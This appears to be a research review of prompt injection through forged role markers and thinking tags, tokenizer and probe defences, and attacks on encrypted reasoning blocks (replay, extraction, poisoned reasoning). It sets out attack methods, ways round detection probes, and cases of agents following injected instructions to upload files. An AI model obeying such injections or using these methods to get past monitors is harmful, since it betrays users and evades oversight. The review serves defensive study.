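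In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, however, encoding the markers as ordinary text made the attack more successful. The instruction was in a forged system message followed by an empty user message, and the average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. With reserved tokens, the model may have treated the empty user message as the latest request and responded to it. Zhan and colleagues' forged block had the same structure but worked better with reserved tokens, perhaps because it was in a tool's output and the agent still had a task to finish. Operators should therefore test this defence on the application it is meant to protect.

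### The tokenizer option as a defence

The tokenizer option that turns typed markers into ordinary text is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* reference page. Even when on, it misses markers that are not declared special. Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers met their conditions. These models use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, the option left intact at least one marker that an outsider could type to mark tool use or reasoning. These 33 configurations had a median of four such markers. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13 and Qwen3 had six, while the Llama and gpt-oss models in the comparison had none.

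Yang and colleagues found a similar figure in a different sample. All 256 tokenizers they tested converted typed markers into reserved tokens by default, and 56.6% still converted at least one marker with the option on. The markers they most often still converted were those for tool calls, tool output and reasoning.

Attackers can exploit these gaps in coverage. Zhan and colleagues forged a block using only tool markers that the option misses. The block ended the current tool output and started a false second one. Reserved tokens raised this attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested, but it was still 18 to 51 points less successful than the forged system message.

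Both teams built a tokenizer step that covers every marker. It encodes outside text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved tokens from characters. In Yang and colleagues' version, called nameless tokenization, control tokens keep their ID numbers but no longer have a spelling that the tokenizer can match in a message.

Simpler fixes can damage text. Zhan and colleagues warn that calling the tokenizer's inner component directly drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji, although it appears to work on the markers a developer would try. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a log. Accuracy was 2.2% when a filter had deleted the markers and 59.9% with nameless tokenization.

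The complete version seems to do little harm in normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs. Agents completed 69.0% of their tasks with it and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, but the test could have missed a drop in task completion smaller than about 14 percentage points.

Attackers can adapt to it, though. Zhan and colleagues first tried six simple respellings of the markers, and then searched 115 to 133 candidates for each model, including ordinary tokens with vectors close to the reserved ones, which MetaBreak had used against token filters. They chose the best candidate on one set of cases and tested it on another:

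| Model | Best attack, no defence | Best of six respellings, defended | Best found by search, defended | Difference between search and no defence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% | 12.2 |

On three of the models, the best substitute was an ordinary token with a nearby vector. On Llama-3.1-8B it was the fourteenth-nearest token and looked nothing like a marker. On Qwen3-8B, again the exception, removing the last vertical bar from each marker was enough.

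The defence therefore works well against attackers who copy a published template but poorly against those who search. The search requires access to the model's weights or a copy of the model to practise on, but its results carried over to new cases, so one person could run it once and share what they found. The complete version adds little overhead, so operators have good reason to use it, but they still need to limit what an agent can do after reading hostile text.

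None of this measures what happens on hosted services that accept only text and convert it to tokens themselves. Edelman and colleagues tested fake markers on closed models served this way.

### What this means for reasoning markers

Zhan and colleagues forged the markers of system and user messages and, in one experiment, of tool output. They did not forge a thinking block, so none of their identity gaps measures how much a reserved thinking tag adds to the effect of forged reasoning.

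Their census applies to thinking tags. Even with the tokenizer option on, both tags stay intact on Qwen3-8B, so a web page that contains them can put real reasoning markers in the model's input.

Reserved thinking tags plausibly also carry some authority of their own. Like role markers, they have their own vectors and appear at real boundaries throughout the model's training on conversations. The tool markers show that a token can have this authority even if the configuration does not declare it special, since that label only affects how the tokenizer handles text.

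The size of the effect for thinking tags is unknown, and there are reasons to expect it to differ from the effect for role markers. Role markers introduce text from somebody else, while thinking tags enclose text that the model normally writes itself. A thinking tag in a tool's output also appears where the model would not normally reason. Forged reasoning has a recognisable style too, so the marker may add less. On gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that removing every tag barely changed how strongly a passage registered as reasoning. Even among role markers, the gap ranged from roughly zero to 65.5 points depending on the model and the attack, so no single figure could be applied to thinking tags.

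Experiments with thinking tags have changed more than whether the tag is a reserved token. *ChatInject* added a thinking block containing one word of agreement to its forged template. On AgentDojo, this raised attack success from 54.8% to 66.1% on Qwen3-235B and from 20.3% to 24.8% on GLM-4.5, but lowered it from 51.4% to 48.6% on gpt-oss-120b. When Illendula and colleagues removed the tags from forged reasoning, they removed the characters along with any reserved tokens. The fivefold difference they found on MiniMax-M2.5 therefore measures the effect of the whole tag, and encoding the tag as ordinary text might prevent most of those attacks or very few.

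## Fake role markers against closed frontier models

Edelman and colleagues tested closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. They assume that the providers' tokenizers turn every typed marker into ordinary tokens. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, but if it is true, every marker in the attack is fake.

The attack is role spoofing, in which text in a tool's output is made to look like a message from the user. It relies on the model giving user messages more authority than tool output, so a model that mistakes the text for the user's request should carry it out. Many other prompt injections instead tell the model to disregard the ranking of roles.

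### The same request from the real user

Edelman and colleagues compared injected requests with the same requests from the real user. For each model, they drew more than 100 random task pairs from the workspace part of AgentDojo, each with a user's task and an attacker's task. In the control runs, the user asked for the user's task and, once the agent had finished, for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the user's task. The attacker's text then used fake role markers to extend the conversation with a reply from the model, a new request from the user, and another tool call with its result.

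| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The margin of error for Opus 5's ratio includes 100%, so the ratio does not show that the model prefers attackers to users. A high ratio is also a poor indicator of danger. Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the requests, whether they came from users or attackers, while Sonnet 5, with a much lower ratio, carried out more of the injected requests than Opus 5 did.

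Opus 5 looks far safer in Anthropic's own tests. Its system card (July 2026) gives a 0.2% success rate for single attempts on a benchmark built from 1,130 attacks that transfer well between models. Those attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as deleting data or moving money, so the model has reason to refuse them no matter who seems to be asking. AgentDojo's tasks, by contrast, range from harmless to obviously malicious.

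Edelman and colleagues also made the permissive assumption that the attacker's text reaches the model exactly as written. AgentDojo normally puts tool output into YAML, a data format that escapes some characters, which can disrupt a fake turn that depends on its layout. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, and the attack did not work on Opus 5. When the researchers instead used JSON, another common format, and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratio was 83.6% on Opus 5 and 82.6% on GPT-5.4. Escaping therefore weakens the attack somewhat, by an amount that depends on the format and the model. The other four models have no results with escaping.

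For a cleaner test, the researchers built their own set of 24 short tasks involving bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and heating controls. In each task, the agent reads one tool result and then takes one action. A typical request is to read the latest email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email names a time and place, or save a note if it doesn't. The user's task and the attacker's task come from the same pool, so the attacker's is not inherently more suspicious than the user's. Every task ends in a different action, so the agent's action shows whose request it followed.

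Without an injection, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time. With one, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, 98.8% on Sonnet 5, 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model here but among the least resistant on AgentDojo, and Opus 4.8 showed the reverse pattern, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

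### Cues from content and cues from structure

These attacks combine text that sounds like a user with markers that look like a new turn. Edelman and colleagues separated the two with a test they call "who said what". They gave a model a finished conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the message containing them was a tool result.

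In the version with misleading content, a single message contained the text of several real messages from different roles, without any markers. A model that infers the role from how a passage sounds will attribute part of that message to the wrong role. In the version with fake structure, the messages contained random web text, which gives no hint of the sender, along with fake markers and role names.

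Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. These results count against Ye and colleagues' view that style alone determines the role, at least as a rule for all models.

The balance between the two cues is less certain. The researchers tried several styles of fake marker on each model and reported the most effective one, which raises the figures for structure. They also found results depend on the exact wording of the question.

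### How training can move the weakness

Edelman and colleagues then trained very small networks to see how a model comes to rely on one cue or the other. In their toy conversations, each message comes from a user, a tool or the model, and consists of random tokens. User and tool messages draw their tokens from two different probability distributions. The model's reply must follow a third distribution after a user message and a fourth after a tool message, so its predictions show which role it has assigned to the previous message.

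The training had three stages that imitate those of a real model:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no separators, and 10% had role names with fake markers.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had correct role names and real special tokens.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations included messages whose content came from the wrong role's distribution, while the correct reply still depended on the true role.

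After the second stage, the two-layer network handled normal conversations and fake markers almost perfectly, but misleading content caused errors. After the third stage, it resisted misleading content but failed on fake markers. An attack that combined both cues worked after either stage. The network's attention also shifted from nearby content to the latest role name, whether the marker before that name was real or fake.

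A mathematical construction in the paper explains why the third stage leaves this gap. It describes a two-layer network that computes a score z, which is positive for "user" and negative for "tool":

z = Σⱼ aⱼ × [(1 − w) × Cⱼ + w × rⱼ]

Here aⱼ is the attention paid to position j, and Cⱼ measures how much the content near that position resembles a user's. The value rⱼ is +1 at the word "user", −1 at the word "tool" and 0 elsewhere. The setting w determines how far the network relies on role names instead of content. Another setting, η, is part of the attention: a role name after a real marker counts fully, while one after a fake marker counts in proportion to η. Three choices of these settings give three rules:

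| Rule | Normal conversation | Misleading content | Fake markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only (w = 0) | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker (w = 1, η = 1) | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only (w = 1, η = 0) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If the training data contains no fake markers, η has no effect on the output, and training cannot favor the third rule over the second. Adversarial training on content rules out only the first rule. The construction shows that such networks exist, but it does not show that training will produce them. Some of the toy model's result is also built in, because its pretraining data teaches the network that fake markers are reliable. Real pretraining data contains transcripts with speaker labels, but it is unknown how strongly these teach the same thing.

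The researchers checked the idea on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers, then gave both new examples of the "who said what" test. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
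| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against one cue did little or nothing against the other. The last column is encouraging, though, because the model resisted Qwen's own format every time, even though the researchers had kept that format out of the training data. They don't report training a copy on both kinds of attack, which is the obvious next experiment. They accept that such training may solve this problem but expect it to be brittle against attacks that nobody thought to include. The test also measured answers to a question, not what an agent does.

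Earlier evidence points to a similar problem in training against injections. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to prioritize system messages over user messages. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints. When the sentence was in the user's message, the model refused the request that followed it 99.8% of the time, compared with 100% before fine-tuning. When the sentence was in the system message, where it had authority, the refusal rate was 99.2%, up from 74% before fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned to react to the sentence rather than its source.

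### Why some open models seem harder to fool

Zhan and colleagues found fake markers much weaker than reserved ones on three of four open model families. Edelman and colleagues reply that modern models remain vulnerable when the attacker implements the attack correctly.

Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block that put the instruction in a forged system message. Edelman and colleagues imitated a whole exchange, phrased the request as a user would, and ended on a forged tool result so that the real markers after it would fit. The second attack's better construction probably explains some of the difference in results, but perhaps not all, since two other forged blocks also left large identity gaps on Llama-3.1-8B.

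Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the models. In the three families, a marker's authority comes mostly from the reserved token's vector, but Qwen3-8B can infer a new turn from the text. If closed frontier models are also good at inferring turns from text, both sets of results can be right. Greater ability would then make a model easier to fool with fake role markers.

The studies also use different baselines, since one compares fake markers with reserved tokens and the other compares them with a real user. On GPT-5.4, the fake user got 96% as much compliance as the real one, so a reserved token could add very little. On Opus 4.8, the figure was 63%, so a reserved token might add a good deal, but only Anthropic could run that test. Outsiders could run Edelman and colleagues' full attack on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4.5 with both encodings, which would show how much the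 construction matters. Until then, the low rates on the three open families shouldn't reassure operators of closed models.

### Probes that compare the label with the model's reading

The server has a record of each message's real role, so it can raise an alarm if the model assigns the text to a different one. The simplest way to check is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues used a user message that quoted a passage and asked whether it came from the user. This method detected every injection on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with no false alarms. But the extra questions take a lot of computing, and an attacker can tell the model how to answer them. Adding one sentence that did so cut detection to 25% on Qwen and 0% on Gemma.

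The alternative is a linear probe on the model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues had suggested using their role probes to detect injections but had not tested this. Edelman and colleagues changed the training data to entire generated conversations with real markers and a realistic order of turns, but with random tokens as the messages. Because the words were random, the probe learned to tell tool output from user and assistant text without relying on style. It scores every token in a tool's output, and one high score is enough to flag the message, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

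On the test data, the probes detected more than 99% of injections with no false alarms, including every injection that contained the sentence designed to distort the model's own answers. They outperformed probes trained directly on injections and the best of more than 100 probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues. The test injections ranged from text that only imitated content to complete forgeries with fake markers, and were included only if they had fooled the model at least once in eight runs.

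The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs and conversations, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, which could still interrupt a busy service regularly. Harmless tool outputs that quote chat logs or explain chat templates would be a harder test, as would an attacker who optimises the text against the probe. The method can only detect text that the model assigns to the wrong role, so it would miss an injection that persuades the model while remaining recognisable as tool output.

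Other recent papers report weaker results for probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted role probes like Ye and colleagues' to detect injections and got scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That probe was trained on separate web documents and measured resemblance to a system message, so the result doesn't contradict Edelman and colleagues'. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes trained on examples of attacks and found that detection often drops in applications missing from the training data. One probe's detection rate fell from 100% to 35%, while another's fell only from 98% to 97%.

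Providers can use probes on closed models, since they have access to the internal activity. Anthropic runs probes in many of its products that check tool results before Claude acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The company tested them with an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models and made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. These are the success rates over all attempts:

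| Model | Reasoning | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 4.11% |

The probes stopped more than half of the successful attacks in each case. They helped less when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the attack success rate for Opus 5 fell from 0.54% to 0.25% with reasoning on and did not improve with reasoning off. For browsing, Anthropic tested the probes only together with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the probes' share of the effect is unknown. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with both defenses in place, compared with success rates of about 4% without them.

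Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the probes and no separate result for fake markers. Edelman and colleagues' attack on Opus 5 may work less often in products that use the probes, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Building the role into every token

A chat template marks the role once, at the start of a message, and the model has to keep track of it from there. Several research groups have instead attached the role to every token in a way that typed text cannot change. Edelman and colleagues correctly point out that these groups did not test forged special tokens, but some of them did test a similar attack, in which the attacker's text contains a finished reply and a new request, both labeled with plain-text role names.

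| Method | What the server changes | Fake turns in the test? | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role embeddings | Adds a learned vector for the role to each token's vector | Yes, measured separately | 92.8% | 59.6% |
| ASIDE | Rotates the vectors of all data tokens | Yes, as part of an average | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Position gaps | Leaves a gap in the position numbers between roles | No | 67% | 38% |
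| Separate streams | Gives each role its own sequence of tokens | Yes, as part of an average | 80.7% | 41.9% |

The rows come from different models and attacks, so the drop within each row is more meaningful than a comparison between rows. All the tests used fairly small models that had not been trained against attacks.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) introduced the role embeddings in the first row and gives the only separate figure for a fake turn. The fake turn succeeded more than 90% of the time against the ordinary model in that comparison, which already used special delimiter tokens. Training on examples of injections, including forged replies, reduced the attack's success to zero with or without role embeddings. When the attacker put text at both ends of the document, which the training examples had not done, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with delimiters alone and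 0.5% with role embeddings added. Role embeddings and training on injections therefore seem to work best together.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found role embeddings much less useful. Averaged across several models, they performed almost the same as ordinary delimiters explained in a prompt. The paper's own method rotates each pair of values in a data token's vector by a quarter turn, from (a, b) to (−b, a). The only new thing the model must learn is how to interpret the rotated vectors. The method distinguishes only instructions from data, but further rotations could represent more roles.

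Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models treated whatever came first in the prompt as the privileged instruction. Position gaps address this shortcut. If the last system token has position k, the first user token has position k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. On Llama-3-8B, this raised correct responses to attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62%, while training stronger vectors for the delimiter tokens raised that rate only to 35%. The gaps helped less against attempts to force an "access granted" reply, where correct responses rose from 33% to 37%.

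*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) makes the largest change. At each step, its model reads one token from every input stream and writes one to every output stream, and it can look back at earlier tokens in every stream. A fake marker in a document stays in the document's stream and cannot open a user's turn. The model's reasoning can also have its own stream, which the server does not fill with outside text. However, the security test had streams only for the system message, the user and the answer, so it did not cover forged reasoning.

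The attacks still succeeded about 42% of the time on both models in that test. In one password-guarding game, they succeeded more than 95% of the time with or without streams. A separate stream reliably shows the model where a text came from, but the model can still follow instructions in that text.

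## Claude: signed and encrypted thinking blocks

When a developer sends reasoning back to Claude, Anthropic's API passes it to the model only if it carries a cryptographic code that Anthropic's own systems produced. A developer who runs an open model, by contrast, can write anything into the reasoning field, and the template will enclose it in real thinking markers. Forging a Claude thinking block therefore takes more than copying a marker or a writing style, but in 2026 researchers found that they could reuse genuine blocks in conversations where the blocks did not belong.

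### The life of a thinking block

Developers receive Claude's reply as a series of blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, each thinking block has a field for readable text and a "signature" field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

The readable text is at most a summary. A second model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the text field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Developers pay for the full reasoning either way, so the billed token count doesn't match the text they receive.

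Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. Claude reasons that it needs a weather tool and requests it. The developer's program runs the tool and sends the result back with the whole conversation so far, including the thinking block, whose signature contains the original reasoning in an encrypted form that the developer cannot read. The server checks and decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt, and Claude continues from there.

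Editing the text of an omitted block (one with an empty text field) has no effect because the server rebuilds the reasoning from the signature and ignores anything in the text field. With gpt-oss or Qwen3.8, the same edit would take effect.

During tool use, developers have to return thinking blocks complete and unchanged. Once the model has finished its answer, they may omit old blocks. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models lose it when the user sends the next message.

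Thinking blocks can contain progress updates as well as reasoning. Several recent models write these updates between tool calls for the person watching, and the API returns each one as a thinking block with its own signature. With summaries on, developers can't tell the updates from reasoning, so a monitor could mistake text written for a viewer as private reasoning.

### What the signature field contains

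The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, examined the field and found no sign of an actual digital signature, which anyone with a public key could check. The field appears to use authenticated encryption instead, in which one secret key both hides the text and exposes any change to it:

(c, t) = Encrypt(K, r, a)

Here r is the reasoning and K is the provider's secret key. The associated data, a, is information that the encryption protects from changes but does not hide. Encryption produces the scrambled text, c, and a short tag, t. When the block comes back, the server uses K to check the tag and rejects the block if anything has changed. Because this check requires K, an outside auditor can't independently confirm that Claude wrote the reasoning in a transcript.

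OpenAI's equivalent is a reasoning item with no readable content and a field called "encrypted_content". Green guessed that this field uses Fernet, a standard format for encrypted messages. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) includes a sample that supports the guess. The sample's first nine bytes decode to Fernet's version number and a timestamp of 22:26 UTC on August 11, 2026, the date of the post.

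Both companies send the reasoning to the developer because their servers don't always store the conversation, as when some customers use a mode in which the provider retains no data. Encryption lets the developer's software store the reasoning between requests without being able to read or change it.

Encryption does not hide the length of the reasoning. Green put a secret in a model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. A user message then asked for a long calculation if a chosen bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the size of the encrypted block signaled the bit's value. So did the response time, which someone using only a chat window could measure.

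### How developers lost control of the reasoning

Anthropic's API initially gave developers much more access:

| Models | Reasoning text returned | What developers can set |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Full text, except passages flagged by safety systems | A token budget |
| Claude 4 to 4.5 | A summary | A token budget |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A summary | Adaptive thinking or a budget; no prefill |
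| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Nothing by default, a summary on request | Adaptive thinking or none; no prefill |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 to 5.2 | Nothing by default, a summary on request | Adaptive thinking only; no prefill |

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Anthropic switched from returning the full text of Claude's reasoning to returning summaries with Claude 4. In October 2025, developers who needed the full reasoning from a Claude 4 model had to contact Anthropic's sales team, according to that month's version of the company's *Extended thinking*.

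Anthropic removed token budgets next. The current version of its *Extended thinking* describes a budget as a target of at least 1,024 tokens, which Claude may undershoot. Claude reasons on every request when it has a budget, but with adaptive thinking it decides whether to reason and for how long, and developers influence this through an effort setting. At low effort, Claude may skip reasoning on easy questions, so an operator who wants to monitor the reasoning has to check that a thinking block is present.

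Starting with the 4.6 models, the API rejects prefill, meaning any request that ends with the beginning of Claude's reply. It already rejected prefill on older models when reasoning was on, so this change mainly removed developers' control over the answer. For example, they can no longer write the opening bracket of a JSON reply and have to use the API's structured-output feature instead.

Developers can still supply complete assistant messages that Claude did not write. For example, Anthropic allows an application to add a turn from another company's model as ordinary text. The signature protects the reasoning, but it does not prove that Claude wrote the visible replies.

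### Replaying a block to a weaker model

In May 2026, Green tested whether the servers would accept an unaltered block in a conversation it didn't come from. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted blocks from other sessions and even other accounts. In one test, Green took an encrypted block in which GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number and sent it to a new session on a different account. The reply included the number, though no one had asked for it. But if the model had originally been instructed to keep something secret, it usually did so even when the block was reused.

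*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) turned this weakness into a working attack. The researchers sent a thinking block from a strong model to a weaker model from the same company and got it to copy out the reasoning. The attack broke neither the encryption nor the strong model's safeguards. The paper appeared in August, and the security writer Schneier publicised it on September 8 in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026).

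The researchers tested the three companies' models in early July:

| Company | Blocks that other models could read | Model used to disclose them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of every model tested except Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | Those of earlier models and GPT-5.6 models, by any GPT-5.6 model | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Those of every model tested | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

Haiku 4.5 disclosed the reasoning in response to one fixed prompt. Luna was more resistant, so the researchers had to vary their prompts and try repeatedly.

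Panfilov and colleagues infer that each company used a single key for all its blocks. That is the simplest explanation, but a server with many keys could have the same flaw, because some blocks contain a key ID that the server could use to find the right key. The underlying fault is that the servers did not check whether a block belonged to the conversation, account or model in the request. Separate keys would help only if the server also restricted where each key worked.

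The researchers had no original text to compare with what they recovered, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens billed. Across 120 programming problems, the two usually matched closely. A matching length does not prove that every word is right, but some text recovered from other people's sessions contained passwords and similar details that appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. This is stronger evidence that the weaker models were reading the blocks.

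A stronger model's reasoning is valuable to anyone training a competing model on its output, a practice called distillation, because it shows how the stronger model reached its answers. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning through Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens for each. If the blocks came from published logs, the attacker would not have to query the stronger model.

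The recovered reasoning also included material the model had withheld from its answer. In one example, Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft after reasoning about how thieves steal particular cars.

### Private data in published logs

Developers often publish records of their agents' work, including encrypted reasoning blocks they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 pieces of reasoning. A language model then searched the text for private data. It flagged only 0.3% of the blocks, but 4.9% of the records contained at least one real sensitive item. The items in records from real users, rather than benchmark runs, included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

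Of the 704 private items from real users' sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user. Users may have removed others from the visible text without being able to remove them from the encrypted block.

Secrets often entered the encrypted reasoning when a user asked an agent to remove them from a conversation before publication. The agent listed the secrets in its reasoning, and the encrypted copy stayed in the log. Users can fix this only by deleting the reasoning blocks. The researchers deleted the secrets they found and advise people to remove all reasoning blocks before publishing a log.

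### How the providers responded

In response to Green's first report, OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security implications in replayed blocks but said it might add a warning for developers. After Panfilov and colleagues reported the full attack, all the providers acknowledged the report, and the attack stopped working.

Someone had already used a similar method against OpenAI on a large scale, copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asking a model in another to write it out. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fit the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated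 model-distillation campaign* that the users did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI but has published no evidence for this. It banned the accounts and fixed the fault that let users decrypt a block in a different conversation.

Anthropic introduced a set of rules called preserved thinking. They tie a block to its origin in three ways:

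| The block is tied to | If a request doesn't match | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| The system message, tools and messages before it | The API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for everyone; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since August 31, 2026 |
| The model that wrote it and certain others | The API drops the block | All models, with different lists of permitted readers |
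| The account that produced it, or a linked one | The API drops the block | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

Panfilov and colleagues had recommended similar measures. In the formula above, *a* would also include an account ID and a fingerprint of the earlier conversation, so a block would fail the check in another account or after a different conversation.

Newer models can pass reasoning to some stronger models but not to weaker ones. Opus 5.5 can read a thinking block from Haiku 5.5, for example, but not the reverse. Older models still share their blocks. According to *Preserved thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, Haiku 4.5 can read blocks from Opus 4.8, the pair the researchers used in their main example. Their attack also stopped working before the new rules took effect on August 31, so something else must now prevent it, perhaps a filter that recognises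 attempts to extract reasoning.

### Anthropic's reasons and the costs

Anthropic's support article of the same title, *Preserved thinking*, gives distillation as the main reason for the change. Someone who changed the earlier messages could trick Claude into writing out its encrypted reasoning. A model trained on that reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. It ties blocks to accounts partly for privacy, since a leaked transcript would otherwise expose the reasoning inside it.

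These reasons fit the evidence, because both the researchers' attack and the campaign against OpenAI depended on moving blocks out of their original conversations. The rules also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to a distillation campaign by DeepSeek. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that US security agencies have also warned of attempts to extract reasoning, though they noted that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

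The rules can also cause errors when applications follow common practices, such as replacing old messages with a summary to shorten a long conversation, inserting reminders into earlier turns, or changing the list of tools partway through a task. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then continues without that reasoning and may write many more tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for these practices, including its own tool for summarising old turns. It also points out that unchanged conversations are cheaper because the server can reuse earlier work.

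Removing a secret from a conversation has become more disruptive. Anthropic advises developers to delete every thinking block after the first place where the secret appears, because any of them might repeat it. In a long task, this could remove most of the agent's reasoning.

Signed and encrypted thinking blocks also limit outside research. Hao and colleagues inserted text into the actual reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 to test whether the models would report its influence. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this directly in Claude's thinking blocks. Researchers also can't read the full reasoning, so they must rely on summaries or whatever Anthropic chooses to publish. Willison used the word "sadly" about the fix for the extraction attack because the recovered text had offered a rare view of how these models reason.

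### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the provider's model wrote the reasoning. Combined with the check on earlier messages, it also shows that the model wrote the reasoning in that conversation. The signature does not show that the ideas came from the model or the user.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this by telling OpenAI's o4-mini that anyone working with PowerPoint files should upload a backup to a particular website. The model included the instruction in its reasoning, and the researchers sent the encrypted reasoning block to GPT-5.6 Sol with an ordinary request for a script to add a slide. The server accepted the block because it was genuine, and the resulting script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's site. The upload instruction did not appear in the visible conversation, where the user or a filter might have noticed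 it.

In a second test, the researchers added a poisoned block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long record of an agent's work. When Opus 4.7 continued the task, it repeatedly uploaded a file about its research methods. Someone who resumes a published task to save time could be attacked this way. The paper gives no success rates for either test and no comparison with the same instruction in visible text, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how much the encrypted block contributes.

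Preserved thinking makes this attack harder to hide. An attacker can no longer insert a block from another conversation, and if they delete the message that planted the instruction, the blocks after it become invalid. The attacker could still publish a complete, unedited conversation that contains the instruction. On models that also tie blocks to an account, the API would drop that reasoning when someone else resumed the task. Opus 5.5 doesn't tie blocks to an account, so its poisoned reasoning could still pass the check, but the text that caused it would remain visible.

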